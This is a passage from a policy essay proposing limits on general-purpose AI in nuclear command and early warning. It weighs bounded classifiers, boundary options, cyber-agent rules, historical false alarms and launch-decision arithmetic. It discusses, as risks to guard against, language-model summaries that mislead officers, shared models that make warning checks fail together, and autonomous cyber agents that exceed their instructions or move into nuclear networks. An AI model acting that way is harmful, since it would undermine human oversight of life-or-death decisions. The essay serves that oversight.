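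This permission should cover only code that people can read. If the general-purpose model produced training data, such as a million artificial images of missile launches, the classifier would learn the model's mistakes, and nobody could find them by reading the classifier's weights. The European rules recognise part of this connection: according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), developers must count the computing they use to generate artificial training data, but not the computing behind artificial data that is already public. A nuclear treaty shouldn't copy that exemption, because errors in public data would affect a classifier just as much.

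### Bounded systems fail too

Critics of the distinction can point out that narrow software also fails in ways its designers didn't expect. According to the European Leadership Network, rule-based systems are unreliable in situations their rules don't cover, and vision models can detect objects that aren't there. The Soviet system that produced the 1983 false alarm was only partly automated. An enemy could also design decoys to fool a classifier.

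A bounded system isn't necessarily safe. A false "missile" label during a crisis could do more harm than a clumsy summary from a general-purpose model. But officers know what kind of mistake to look for in a classifier, since it can only give the wrong label, and they can compare that label with a second sensor. A general-purpose model's brief could mislead them through a false statement, a missing fact or a bad argument, and they would have to read the original reports to find the error.

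The objection is therefore a better reason to add conditions for bounded systems than to admit general-purpose ones. A state should have to record separate failure limits for false alarms and missed attacks, and say which trials were simulated. If an input falls outside the range its engineers tested, the program should report that it can't classify the input instead of choosing the nearest label. The existing rule of dual phenomenology should extend to the software, with a separate program of a different design for each kind of sensor.

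The definition of a bounded system should also change. Negotiators could require a program to meet four conditions: it accepts only inputs in a listed format, produces only listed outputs, does not change after approval and cannot operate other software. A program derived from a general-purpose model, or trained with more compute than an agreed figure, could still qualify, but the state would have to show that it had removed the model's other abilities. If the military later replaced a sensor, the inputs would change, and engineers would have to repeat the tests before anyone used the program again.

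## Which systems belong to the strategic core

Even if states agreed on what counts as a bounded system, they would still have to decide where to prohibit general-purpose AI. A model that summarises reports could run in a nuclear command post, an intelligence agency or an ordinary headquarters, and the president might read its summaries in each case. Negotiators could draw the boundary of the strategic core in at least three places.

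### Three possible boundaries

A narrow boundary would cover only the launch decision and the order that carries it out. It would keep general-purpose AI out of the equipment that confirms the president's identity, sends the order and lets crews check it. This would be the easiest boundary to negotiate because it matches the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, which the treaty would make binding. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that the statement did not extend to the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

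A ban covering only the decision to launch would prohibit almost nothing anyone wants to do. Christopher Ford of the New Paradigms Forum calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" because leaders are very unlikely to give this power to a computer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an elected leader who proposed doing so could expect to lose office, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share control. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have disavowed launch by algorithm without formally renouncing it, so a binding text would still add a formal commitment.

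A rule covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons would probably draw support from people who want AI in the rest of the system. Chris McGuire, the former official who told ChinaTalk that "no AI in NC3" was a mistake, would limit the rule in this way. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* is also closer to this position than to a wider ban.

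A middle boundary would cover all of NC3, including early warning and the conference at which officers brief the president. A model used at these stages could create a false alarm or leave a vital fact out of a brief. The 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23 are the most likely supporters, since they asked for human control over NC3 systems as a whole. However, they did not ask for a ban, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

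The burden is greater because staff would lose tools they want for summarising and for defending networks. Governments would also have to decide what NC3 includes. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that even the fullest descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed or could feed into them. He thinks the boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

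American doctrine lists five functions of nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Software that helps choose targets is part of planning, so by that list it belongs inside the middle boundary. But a planner may run it on a staff computer that nobody classifies as NC3 equipment. The sketch treaty names planning and targeting explicitly, which avoids a dispute over whether such software is covered. Any real treaty should do the same.

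A wide boundary would add everything that feeds NC3, such as intelligence fusion, which combines reports from many sources. It would also add threats such as conventional strikes on nuclear forces, submarine tracking and cyber operations against command networks. A threat to mobile launchers adds to the pressure to strike first, as Chen and Zhu argued. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) points out that AI could increase this threat by finding the launchers and making long-range conventional weapons more accurate.

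Su and colleagues want states to set red lines for the extent and type of AI in "nuclear and related systems", but they do not propose banning general-purpose AI from all of them. States with small arsenals would probably gain most from a wide boundary, because they have fewer weapons to lose. But a wide boundary would place a very heavy burden on intelligence agencies, navies and air forces that spend most of their time on other work.

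### Satellites, missiles and networks with two jobs

These boundaries are harder to draw because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. The United States built its infrared warning satellites mainly to detect Soviet missile launches, but in the 1991 Gulf War they also detected Iraqi Scud missiles and helped warn the troops in their path. The satellites that replaced them do both jobs too.

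Warning soldiers of a regional missile attack and warning of an attack on the United States call for different software settings. A false alarm that sends soldiers to a shelter for ten minutes does little harm, and STRATCOM's doctrine for regional warning allows some false alarms. A false alarm about an attack on the United States could reach the president. A program tuned to warn soldiers would therefore be too quick to report a missile if nuclear warning officers also relied on it.

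If a treaty put the whole satellite inside the core, the army would lose general-purpose AI for battlefield warning. A better solution is to duplicate the data once it reaches the ground. Nuclear warning officers would process one copy with bounded software, and conventional forces could use the other however they chose.

Missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads are hard to place inside or outside the strategic core. Saalman lists the CJ-10, a cruise missile of this kind, among the Chinese weapons she associates with AI for autonomy. If the agreement classified weapons by missile type, China would have to apply nuclear rules to CJ-10s with conventional warheads. If it classified them by warhead, a launcher would enter or leave the core whenever its crew swapped one kind for the other, and a rival watching by satellite might not be able to tell which rules applied.

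This may matter less for the software inside the missile, because guidance is a specialised task that a bounded program can do. It matters more for the software that plans the missile's missions. The United States has the same difficulty with the B-52H bomber, which flies both nuclear and conventional missions. Saalman names it among the US systems where AI may be helping with maintenance and planning. She also notes that the United States promises "human control" for nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional weapons, so crews of the same aircraft could work under two standards.

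In China, according to a report Saalman cites, sensor data would go to the joint theatre command posts, but nuclear orders would probably bypass the joint command that runs conventional campaigns. China could therefore separate its launch orders from conventional operations much more easily than its warning data, which gives it a practical reason to prefer the narrow boundary.

The United States plans to connect the two missions more closely. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, or JADC2, is meant to link sensors and forces across all the military services, and the fourth of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Fujimoto and Benz describe the strategy's three pillars as "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI mainly in the second, where software organises and analyses incoming data for commanders. A combined version, CJADC2, extends the network to important allies.

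The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) lists the need to align NC3 with CJADC2 and the division of purchasing among several organisations as bureaucratic problems of modernisation. These problems make it more likely that a language model will be connected to NC3 by accident, since one office might buy the model for CJADC2 while another connects CJADC2 to a warning centre.

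Under the middle boundary, the Pentagon would have to redesign the fourth line of effort so that data could leave NC3 but AI products could not freely enter it. There may still be time to do this cheaply. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon create a framework to guide CJADC2 investments and measure progress, which suggests much of the design was unsettled. Perry World House argues that militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that will keep changing for years.

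Separating all nuclear systems from conventional ones might have its own dangers. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes contradictory theories about entanglement. An enemy may leave a shared satellite alone because attacking it could look like the start of a nuclear war. If the United States built separate satellites for conventional warning, the enemy might attack those more readily. But an enemy that needed to blind American troops might attack the shared satellite anyway, and the president would have to guess why. Since nobody has settled this, an AI treaty should require separate software and networks but leave states free to share satellites.

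### Ten systems and three boundaries

"Inside" in the table means the ban on general-purpose AI would apply. Bounded software could still do the job if it passed its tests.

| System | Narrow boundary | Middle boundary | Wide boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch authentication | Inside | Inside | Inside | It proves that the order is genuine |
| Infrared satellite processing | Outside | Inside | Inside | It supplies the first evidence of an attack |
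| Language model that summarises intelligence for a commander | Outside | Inside only if it serves a nuclear warning or command post | Inside | It shapes beliefs about the enemy's intentions |
| Nuclear target planning | Outside | Inside if the treaty defines NC3 by function | Inside | It determines which options exist |
| Missile-defence fire control | Outside | Outside, though its sensors may be inside | Inside | It could stop a rival's retaliation |
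| Predictive maintenance | Outside, except on launch-order equipment | Inside for NC3 equipment | Inside for all nuclear forces | A missed fault could block a warning or an order |
| Network defence | Inside only on networks that carry launch orders | Inside on all NC3 networks | Inside on connected networks too | It can cut a link as well as protect it |
| Submarine detection | Outside | Outside | Inside | It threatens a second-strike force |
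| Autonomous nuclear torpedo | Only its launch order is inside | Its command links are inside | Inside | It delivers a weapon and may be hard to recall |
| Staff office chatbot | Outside | Outside if it has no route into NC3 | Inside if its output may reach a nuclear briefing | Staff may copy its work into other reports |

For several of these systems, where the boundary falls makes little practical difference. Launch authentication compares codes, which simple software does better than a language model. Bounded programs also suit predictive maintenance and most sensor processing. A wider boundary would add testing and paperwork for these systems but would not take away a tool that crews need.

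A rule about software types would not address every risk from autonomous nuclear weapons. Poseidon, which Russia announced in 2018, is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. A bounded autopilot could steer it across an ocean, so even the wide boundary would not stop Russia from deploying it. The greater concern is that humans may be unable to call it back after launch, because radio signals do not travel far through seawater. A treaty would need a separate rule requiring human control after launch, or a ban on the weapon itself.

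Missile-defence fire control, the software that assigns interceptors to targets and calculates when to fire, falls between the middle and wide boundaries. It plays no part in nuclear launch decisions, and its deadlines are too short for a written brief. But a rival may see a missile shield as a way to block its retaliation after a first strike. If the parties left fire control outside the core, they would still have to stop a general-purpose model in the missile-defence network from sending its own assessments to nuclear warning officers.

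Adopting the middle boundary would mean giving up the most in network defence. Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity was continuing, and the US Army is already using AI agents elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents. A separate effort, Project Griffin, aims to build agents that detect malicious activity on Army networks and respond to it autonomously. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argues that defenders must have the same technology as attackers.

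His argument is a serious objection to the middle boundary, because a treaty that weakened the defence of nuclear networks could make war more likely. But an agent that wrongly disconnected a computer on a nuclear network could block an order to stop an attack, while the same mistake in an Army office would only be an annoyance. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents outside the core study a copy of the network's traffic and alert human defenders, who would make any changes. Agents could also look for flaws in new software before engineers install it. Waiting for humans to act would be slower than automatic defence, and in a very fast attack they might be too late.

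### How a summary gets inside

An office chatbot could be more dangerous than a torpedo's autopilot, though it looks harmless. Suppose an analyst asks it to summarise 40 intercepted messages about an enemy's submarines, and it omits two that describe the submarines' movements as an annual exercise. The analyst pastes the summary into a daily intelligence report, a regional headquarters uses the report in its own assessment, and an officer reads a sentence from that assessment to the president. Only the analyst knows that the sentence is based on a chatbot's summary.

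In this example, a general-purpose AI's mistake has reached the president even though no such AI has operated inside the middle boundary. Shanahan considers this indirect influence an immediate and underestimated risk. In 2025 he found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, but he thought its spread into nearby systems was "all but certain". He also warns that leaders may not realise AI has shaped what they know. American agencies were already testing generative AI for work unrelated to nuclear weapons.

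Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would do more of this work, combining satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections human analysts might miss. Such a tool could catch a real threat early, but it could also report a connection that does not exist, and analysts would have trouble disproving it if they had not seen it in the data themselves.

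Agahi gives an example from conventional war of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. During the 2026 war against Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which made targeting much faster. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. A bad target is different from a false missile warning, but in both cases the officer at the end of the process may see a confident conclusion and not the evidence against it.

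The wide boundary would deal with this route by banning general-purpose AI from any work that might inform a nuclear decision, which could cover almost every intelligence report about another nuclear power. Analysts would lose a useful tool for thousands of routine reports to protect the few that reach a president in a crisis, and many analysts would probably use it anyway. It makes more sense to leave the analysts outside the core and control what crosses the boundary.

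### Labels, one-way links and separate sensors

At a minimum, Shanahan wants American leaders to demand explicit disclosure whenever staff use generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This is cheap and needs no new networks. Article 4 of the sketch treaty includes a similar rule.

A useful label would identify each claim that came from a model and list the claim's original sources. A generic "AI-assisted" label would soon become useless because it would appear on nearly everything. Without labels that trace claims to their sources, a commander may mistake ten reports that repeat one model's reading of the same intercepted message for ten sources that agree.

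However, a label marking a paragraph as machine-written is lost when an officer rewrites the paragraph or repeats it by telephone without mentioning the label. Even a commander who sees the label may trust the paragraph too much, because the label does not show what the machine left out.

A one-way data link is harder to bypass. Engineers can build one from an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Secret networks often use links that let data in but not out, to prevent leaks. Such a link would not stop an AI-written summary from entering a warning centre.

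Nuclear warning data should usually flow in one direction, out of the core. The warning centre could send satellite data to missile-defence crews, conventional headquarters and AI laboratories, but no program at those sites could use the link to change anything in the core. This would let the United States keep much of the benefit of JADC2.

But a warning centre needs intelligence, exercise schedules and software updates from outside, so it would need a second route on which officers check what comes in. Short messages in a fixed format, such as the time and place of an announced missile test, could pass quickly, but a human would have to compare free text with the sources. Even with these checks, a conventional commander could ask a language model about the exported data and telephone the nuclear command post with its answer.

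The existing rule of dual phenomenology requires independent sensor channels to confirm an attack, which protects against a mistake in one of them. To preserve that protection, at least one complete chain from sensor to leader would have to work without any general-purpose AI, including in the summary that officers read aloud.

Checking one warning channel against another greatly reduces false alarms if the channels' errors are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two channels gives one false alarm for every 1,000 harmless events. If their errors are unrelated, both will give a false alarm together once in a million events. Now suppose both depend on a shared model that causes them to give a false alarm together once in 10,000 events. The chance of a joint false alarm rises about a hundredfold, although each channel looks almost as reliable as before when engineers test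 it separately.

Separate sensors can confirm that a missile is in flight, but no sensor can detect whether an enemy intends to launch one tomorrow. The closest equivalent for checking judgments about intentions is a small team of analysts who read the original intelligence without AI and report separately. They would be slower than colleagues who use AI and could cover only the most important questions.

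Each remedy suits a different part of the system. Independent channels are most valuable for judging whether an attack is under way, and outward links let shared satellites serve conventional forces safely. Labels are the only affordable choice for most intelligence reports, but they are the weakest protection, so a president should know before a crisis how much of the usual briefing depends on them.

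### Cyber operations against nuclear command

Enemy software can break into nuclear command, which is also exposed to mistaken summaries passed on by its own staff. A cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) threatens a state's ability to receive warnings and send orders. If the state suspects that its command network is about to fail, it may decide to launch while it still can. The state also can't easily tell spying from sabotage, because both may begin in the same way.

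AI agents would make the intruder's intentions even harder to judge. The proposals Brookings published address this danger and extend beyond nuclear command. Melanie Sisson's rule that only humans may start an AI-enabled cyberattack would also cover strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare to his ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command. The concern, as The Straits Times explains, is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack.

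These limits restrict who controls an attack but still allow a state to carry one out. Under Sisson's rule, an American officer could still order an AI-enabled attack on Chinese nuclear command. A treaty with the wide boundary would forbid using general-purpose AI in that attack even if a human ordered it, but the officer could still use older methods. To protect NC3 from attack by any means, states would need a direct ban on attacking it, which the Future of Life Institute's framework includes.

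Sisson's and Jiang's proposals differ in how well they handle entanglement. Suppose a human approves an agent's attack on a regional air-defence network, and the agent follows a connection into nuclear command. The attacker might claim to have respected Sisson's limit because a human started the operation. Jiang's wording handles this case better because the agent took the final step into nuclear command by itself.

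Neither rule would specify which computers the agent must avoid. Each side could give the other a list of its protected networks, but the other side could use that list to choose targets. States could instead instruct their agents to stop whenever they find signs of nuclear command, though an agent might do damage before it recognised those signs. The safest limit would confine an agent to a short list of approved targets and require human permission before it moved to any other network.

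The US Army's use of agents makes this a practical matter. MeriTalk quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, as saying that agents help to operate, defend "or attack the network". He said a human was still in the loop for all their work, but that the command would gradually decide which tasks they could do alone. He did not say that any of them had nuclear targets. Still, it would be easier to agree on limits now than after both countries rely on agents that move between networks without human approval.

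Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country took the response for an attack, a call could establish that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, has doubts about the idea, The Straits Times reports. Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident, and she says a Chinese response can take days because nobody wants to speak before the top leaders have decided what to say. Duty officers on a hotline would need standing permission to give a few simple answers, such as "we did not order this", without waiting.

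### Why some states would reject the wide boundary

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons so that the enemy can't use them. A state can do this with conventional missiles, submarines or cyber operations as well as with nuclear weapons. A government that relies on these methods would lose a lot under the wide boundary.

American planners use the phrase "left of launch" for action against missiles before they take off. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase's apparent first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, which recommended such action as part of a cheaper approach to missile defence. The article reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict a nuclear launch and identify what the United States could disable to prevent one.

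A government threatened by a small nuclear power such as North Korea would see using AI to find missile launchers as defence. If AI could help find ten launchers before they fired, the government would think the wide boundary protected the attacker's missiles at the expense of its own cities. The government would also get little in return if the small power had no comparable ability to hunt its forces.

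If the small power believed it was about to lose its launchers to this capability, it might disperse them, give local commanders more authority or fire first. Software that wrongly predicted a launch could cause one by prompting a pre-emptive strike. These risks are a strong reason to limit counterforce, but they are unlikely to persuade a state that thinks it would win.

Military planners would also object on practical grounds, because navies use the same sensors to find missile submarines and submarines that threaten merchant ships, and the same analysts search for nuclear and conventional launchers. A navy can't switch off its AI whenever it is following a nuclear-armed submarine, because it may not know which kind it has found.

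The wide boundary would also leave in place much of the danger it is meant to prevent. Bounded programs could still track submarines, find launchers in satellite images, and guide conventional missiles, so a state could lose confidence in its second-strike force even if its rival fully complied with the agreement.

An agreement should therefore treat the systems that inform nuclear command separately from those that threaten it. A ban on general-purpose AI makes sense for warning, nuclear planning and the president's briefing, where an unpredictable summary could mislead the person deciding. For threats from outside, the agreement should limit what states do, whatever software they use. The United States has some reason to accept such limits despite its interest in counterforce, because it depends on submarines that a rival might one day learn to find. One possible limit would keep anti-submarine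 forces out of agreed patrol areas, although a state would have to reveal roughly where its submarines were to protect them.

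## What a slower human response costs

Keeping general-purpose AI out of nuclear warning and the president's briefing would leave more of the reading and checking to people, who are slower than software. In a crisis that lasts for weeks, the delay would hardly matter. But if a president wants to retaliate before enemy warheads land, everything from detection to launch has to happen within the missiles' flight time. The harm from the delay therefore depends on how many minutes AI could save, and on how much a country would lose by not launching in time.

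### The thirty-minute clock

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast could take about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair timed each step of an American response to a missile from Russia. The last column of the table adds a judgement on whether AI could shorten each step.

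| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine | No |
| 1 to 4 | Warning officers report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Yes, and a bounded program could do it |
| 4 to 9 | Staff notify the president and connect advisers | No, people have to reach a telephone |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander explains the threat and the options | Slightly |
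| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and officers confirm the attack | No, the missiles have to come into view |
| 10 to 17 | The president decides | Only by making the information easier to understand |
| 17 to 20 | The president proves his identity and the Pentagon sends the order | By seconds, with simple software |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles | By seconds, with simple software |
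| 22 to 27 | The silo missiles leave | No |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land | No |

AI could save the most time at the assessment stage. If software could reliably assess the warning as soon as a satellite detected the launch, the president would gain about three minutes. But a bounded program could do this, and the sketch treaty would allow it. A general-purpose model would be more useful for the briefing, which lasts only a minute, and for drafting new options. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president can choose from prepared war plans or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM for an alternative. A language model might be able to draft an alternative quickly enough during an attack. A ban would give up this benefit, though nobody would have time to check whether the new plan made sense.

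Other delays have little to do with processing information. Blair writes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. He also knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. The steps after the president's decision need reliability more than extra speed.

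Published estimates of the president's share of the 30 minutes vary widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' upper limit is 12 minutes, the Congressional Research Service says less than ten, and Blair allows about seven. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because analysts disagree about how long the launch takes. Brown and Lewis, writing for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, put it at two minutes for silo missiles and 12 for submarines. Blair allows about five minutes between the president's decision and the first silo launch, and five more for the rest of the missiles to leave. A declassified 1975 study by the RAND research institute, described by the National Security Archive (2019), found that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the decision.

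A submarine attack is much harder to fit into this schedule. If the first warheads landed after 15 minutes, the president would have to decide by minute 10 to launch even one silo missile before then, and minute 10 is when the briefing ends in Blair's timeline. Instant assessment would give the president three minutes to act, relying on a program's assessment. Even that would not help if the attack went undetected, and Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

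The deadline applies only to silo missiles. In Blair's account, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when warheads have already begun to land, and bombers attack 8 to 12 hours after the launch.

The president might not get the minutes AI saves, since a military could use them to launch sooner. Kimball warns that the faster pace AI allows could weaken human oversight of both the main decisions and the plans behind them.

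### Four false alarms

Early-warning officers often deal with suspicious signals. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, lists 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers brought in senior commanders four times in that period. They had never reached the next stage, which includes the president.

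On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and "inexplicably" reached the live display. The more common explanation is that a technician had loaded a training tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure after four months of work. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

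The false data lasted three minutes, and NORAD took eight to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives six minutes rather than eight, by which time satellite data had failed to confirm any missiles. The warning centre also contacted radar sites, which had detected no attack. According to the same account, fairly calm relations with the Soviet Union encouraged scepticism from the start.

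By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told in a call at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A minute before he planned to wake the president, he learned that other warning systems showed no launches.

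Lin claims that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified this attack as real, but that depends on where the AI got its data. Officers found the mistake by bypassing the computer and asking the radar sites. A program with its own connection to each radar could have detected the same contradiction, but one that read only NORAD's processed data could not.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

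*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified records to reconstruct the events. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and silo missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines at 2:27, and a minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. But more numbers appeared, the Pentagon's duty officer called two conferences, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended at 2:58, half an hour after NORAD's correct report. It had lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia.

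Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts dismissed the attack within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts saw different numbers. A language model's mistake would probably be harder to catch. Its summary could be coherent, and every command post that received it would read the same thing, so officers would have only the sensors to check it against. The 2023 reconstruction adds that if a screen showed an AI's assessment instead of a number, a call to NORAD might not settle the matter, because NORAD might not know how the program had reached its assessment.

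The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Officers ended their conference four minutes after the first false display, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes. NZPA-Reuter's *Second false 'alert'* reported at the time that each June alert lasted three minutes. That is close to the time officers needed to learn that the alarms were false, but the alerts lasted much longer. The delay came from the procedures for standing down, so faster analysis would not have helped much.

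The repairs were mostly simple. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's numbers with data straight from the sensors before alerting crews. NORAD installed a display that let it see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. It also built a separate site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the 1979 alarm, but the request failed for lack of money.

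Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly. In later testimony to Congress, the GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" in the false alarms of those years. These judgements are compatible, because commanders readied forces in response to false data but took no step they couldn't reverse.

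Public records of the two best-known Russian alarms are less detailed. Soviet radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the Soviet Union added satellites in 1983 to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes. That September, sunlight caused a false alarm from one of them. The satellite, the sun and an American missile field were in a rare alignment, and high clouds probably reflected the light. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would be so small and also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

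The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite that watched the same missile fields from another angle. A better classifier might not have solved the problem, because the system was new and its engineers had no earlier example of this reflection to train it on. It is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a launch. Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of the time unclear, and Soviet plans may have required actual explosions before any launch.

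President Boris Yeltsin said that the Norwegian research rocket of January 1995 had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). The radars had detected a real rocket, so a second sensor would have confirmed the detection. Officers needed to know where the rocket was going, which tracking could show within minutes, and why someone had launched it, which an up-to-date list of planned launches could show at once.

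In March 1980, Soviet forces set off an American alarm when they fired missiles in a training exercise and one track seemed to threaten Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. American commanders ended their conference after five minutes, once they knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Odom (1980) reported this to Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

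AI could shorten some of these checks. Lin thinks it could resolve conflicting signals faster, though it might also produce more false signs of an attack. Agahi points out that a program may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. Petrov relied on that kind of context when he asked himself how the United States would start a war.

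### The value of a second check

A few minutes spent on a second check can be worth more than minutes saved on the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that only 1 alarm in 100,000 comes from a real attack. A check, such as looking for the missiles on radar, confirms 99 per cent of real attacks but wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms.

Out of 100 million alarms, 1,000 would be real. The check would confirm 990 of those, along with about 100,000 false alarms, so the chance that a confirmed alarm is real would be 990 in about 101,000, or roughly 1 per cent. A second check that was just as accurate and completely independent would confirm 980 of the 990 real attacks and 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. The chance would then be 980 in 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

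Now suppose the same AI model interprets the data for both checks, and when it wrongly confirms an alarm on the first check, it does so again on the second nine times out of ten. About 90,000 false alarms would pass both checks, along with the 980 real attacks. The president would hear that two separate sensors had confirmed an attack, but the chance that it was real would still be only about 1 per cent. Even if the model repeated its mistake only one time in ten, the chance would be about 9 per cent.

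The result depends heavily on the starting chance that an alarm is real. Hart and Goldwater's count averages about 98 possible threats a year. If 1 in 100,000 of those were real, the United States would expect one attack in about a thousand years. During a war between nuclear powers, an alarm would be much more likely to be real. If the starting chance were 1 in 100, a single confirmation would raise it to 91 per cent.

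Officers should take an alarm more seriously in wartime, but they would then also be more likely to believe a false alarm from a faulty computer. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have led commanders to launch bombers, or worse, if they had happened in a more tense period.

In Blair's timeline, the president has time to wait for ground radar, because it reports between minutes 10 and 15 and the president doesn't have to decide until minute 17. For missiles launched from submarines, Hart and Goldwater say a different set of radars should detect them within minutes of launch. So the United States usually has time to get an independent check from a second sensor, as long as the people or programs interpreting its data don't depend on the first.

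### When prompt launch pays

Even a very likely attack doesn't automatically justify a prompt launch, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that the attack is real. If it is and the president waits, the country suffers an added loss, D. If it isn't and the president launches, the loss is F. Waiting has an expected cost of pD, and launching has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Prompt launch pays only if

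pD > (1 − p)F.

The same condition is equivalent to p > F/(F + D). If F is ten times D, p must exceed 10/11, or 90.9 per cent. The two independent confirmations in the example give a p of 90.7 per cent, just below that threshold. If F is 100 times D, p must exceed 99 per cent.

D covers only the extra damage from waiting, since the country suffers the first attack either way. For the United States, D is mainly the silo missiles it would lose and the risk that the attack would cut off the president from the remaining forces. F is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, including the enemy's retaliation. A president with submarines at sea has good reason to think F is far larger than D.

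Supporters of prompt launch can argue that D is larger than this suggests. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, describes circumstances in which the United States could benefit from using nuclear weapons quickly: to destroy some of the enemy's weapons before they were fired, to use its own before they or their command system were lost, or to restore deterrence after a first enemy strike. The institute says that not striking could sometimes leave the country in "a graver situation", but also that the time available might be hours or days, in which case a president could wait for better evidence and still act.

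The formula leaves out deterrence before the crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts believe that having both prompt and delayed options makes an enemy less likely to attack. If so, giving up prompt launch would weaken deterrence even if using it would almost always be a bad decision. This is a reason to keep the option and leave an enemy unsure whether it would be used. It is a much weaker reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because by then either deterrence has failed or there was no attack to deter. A president could also privately resolve to wait.

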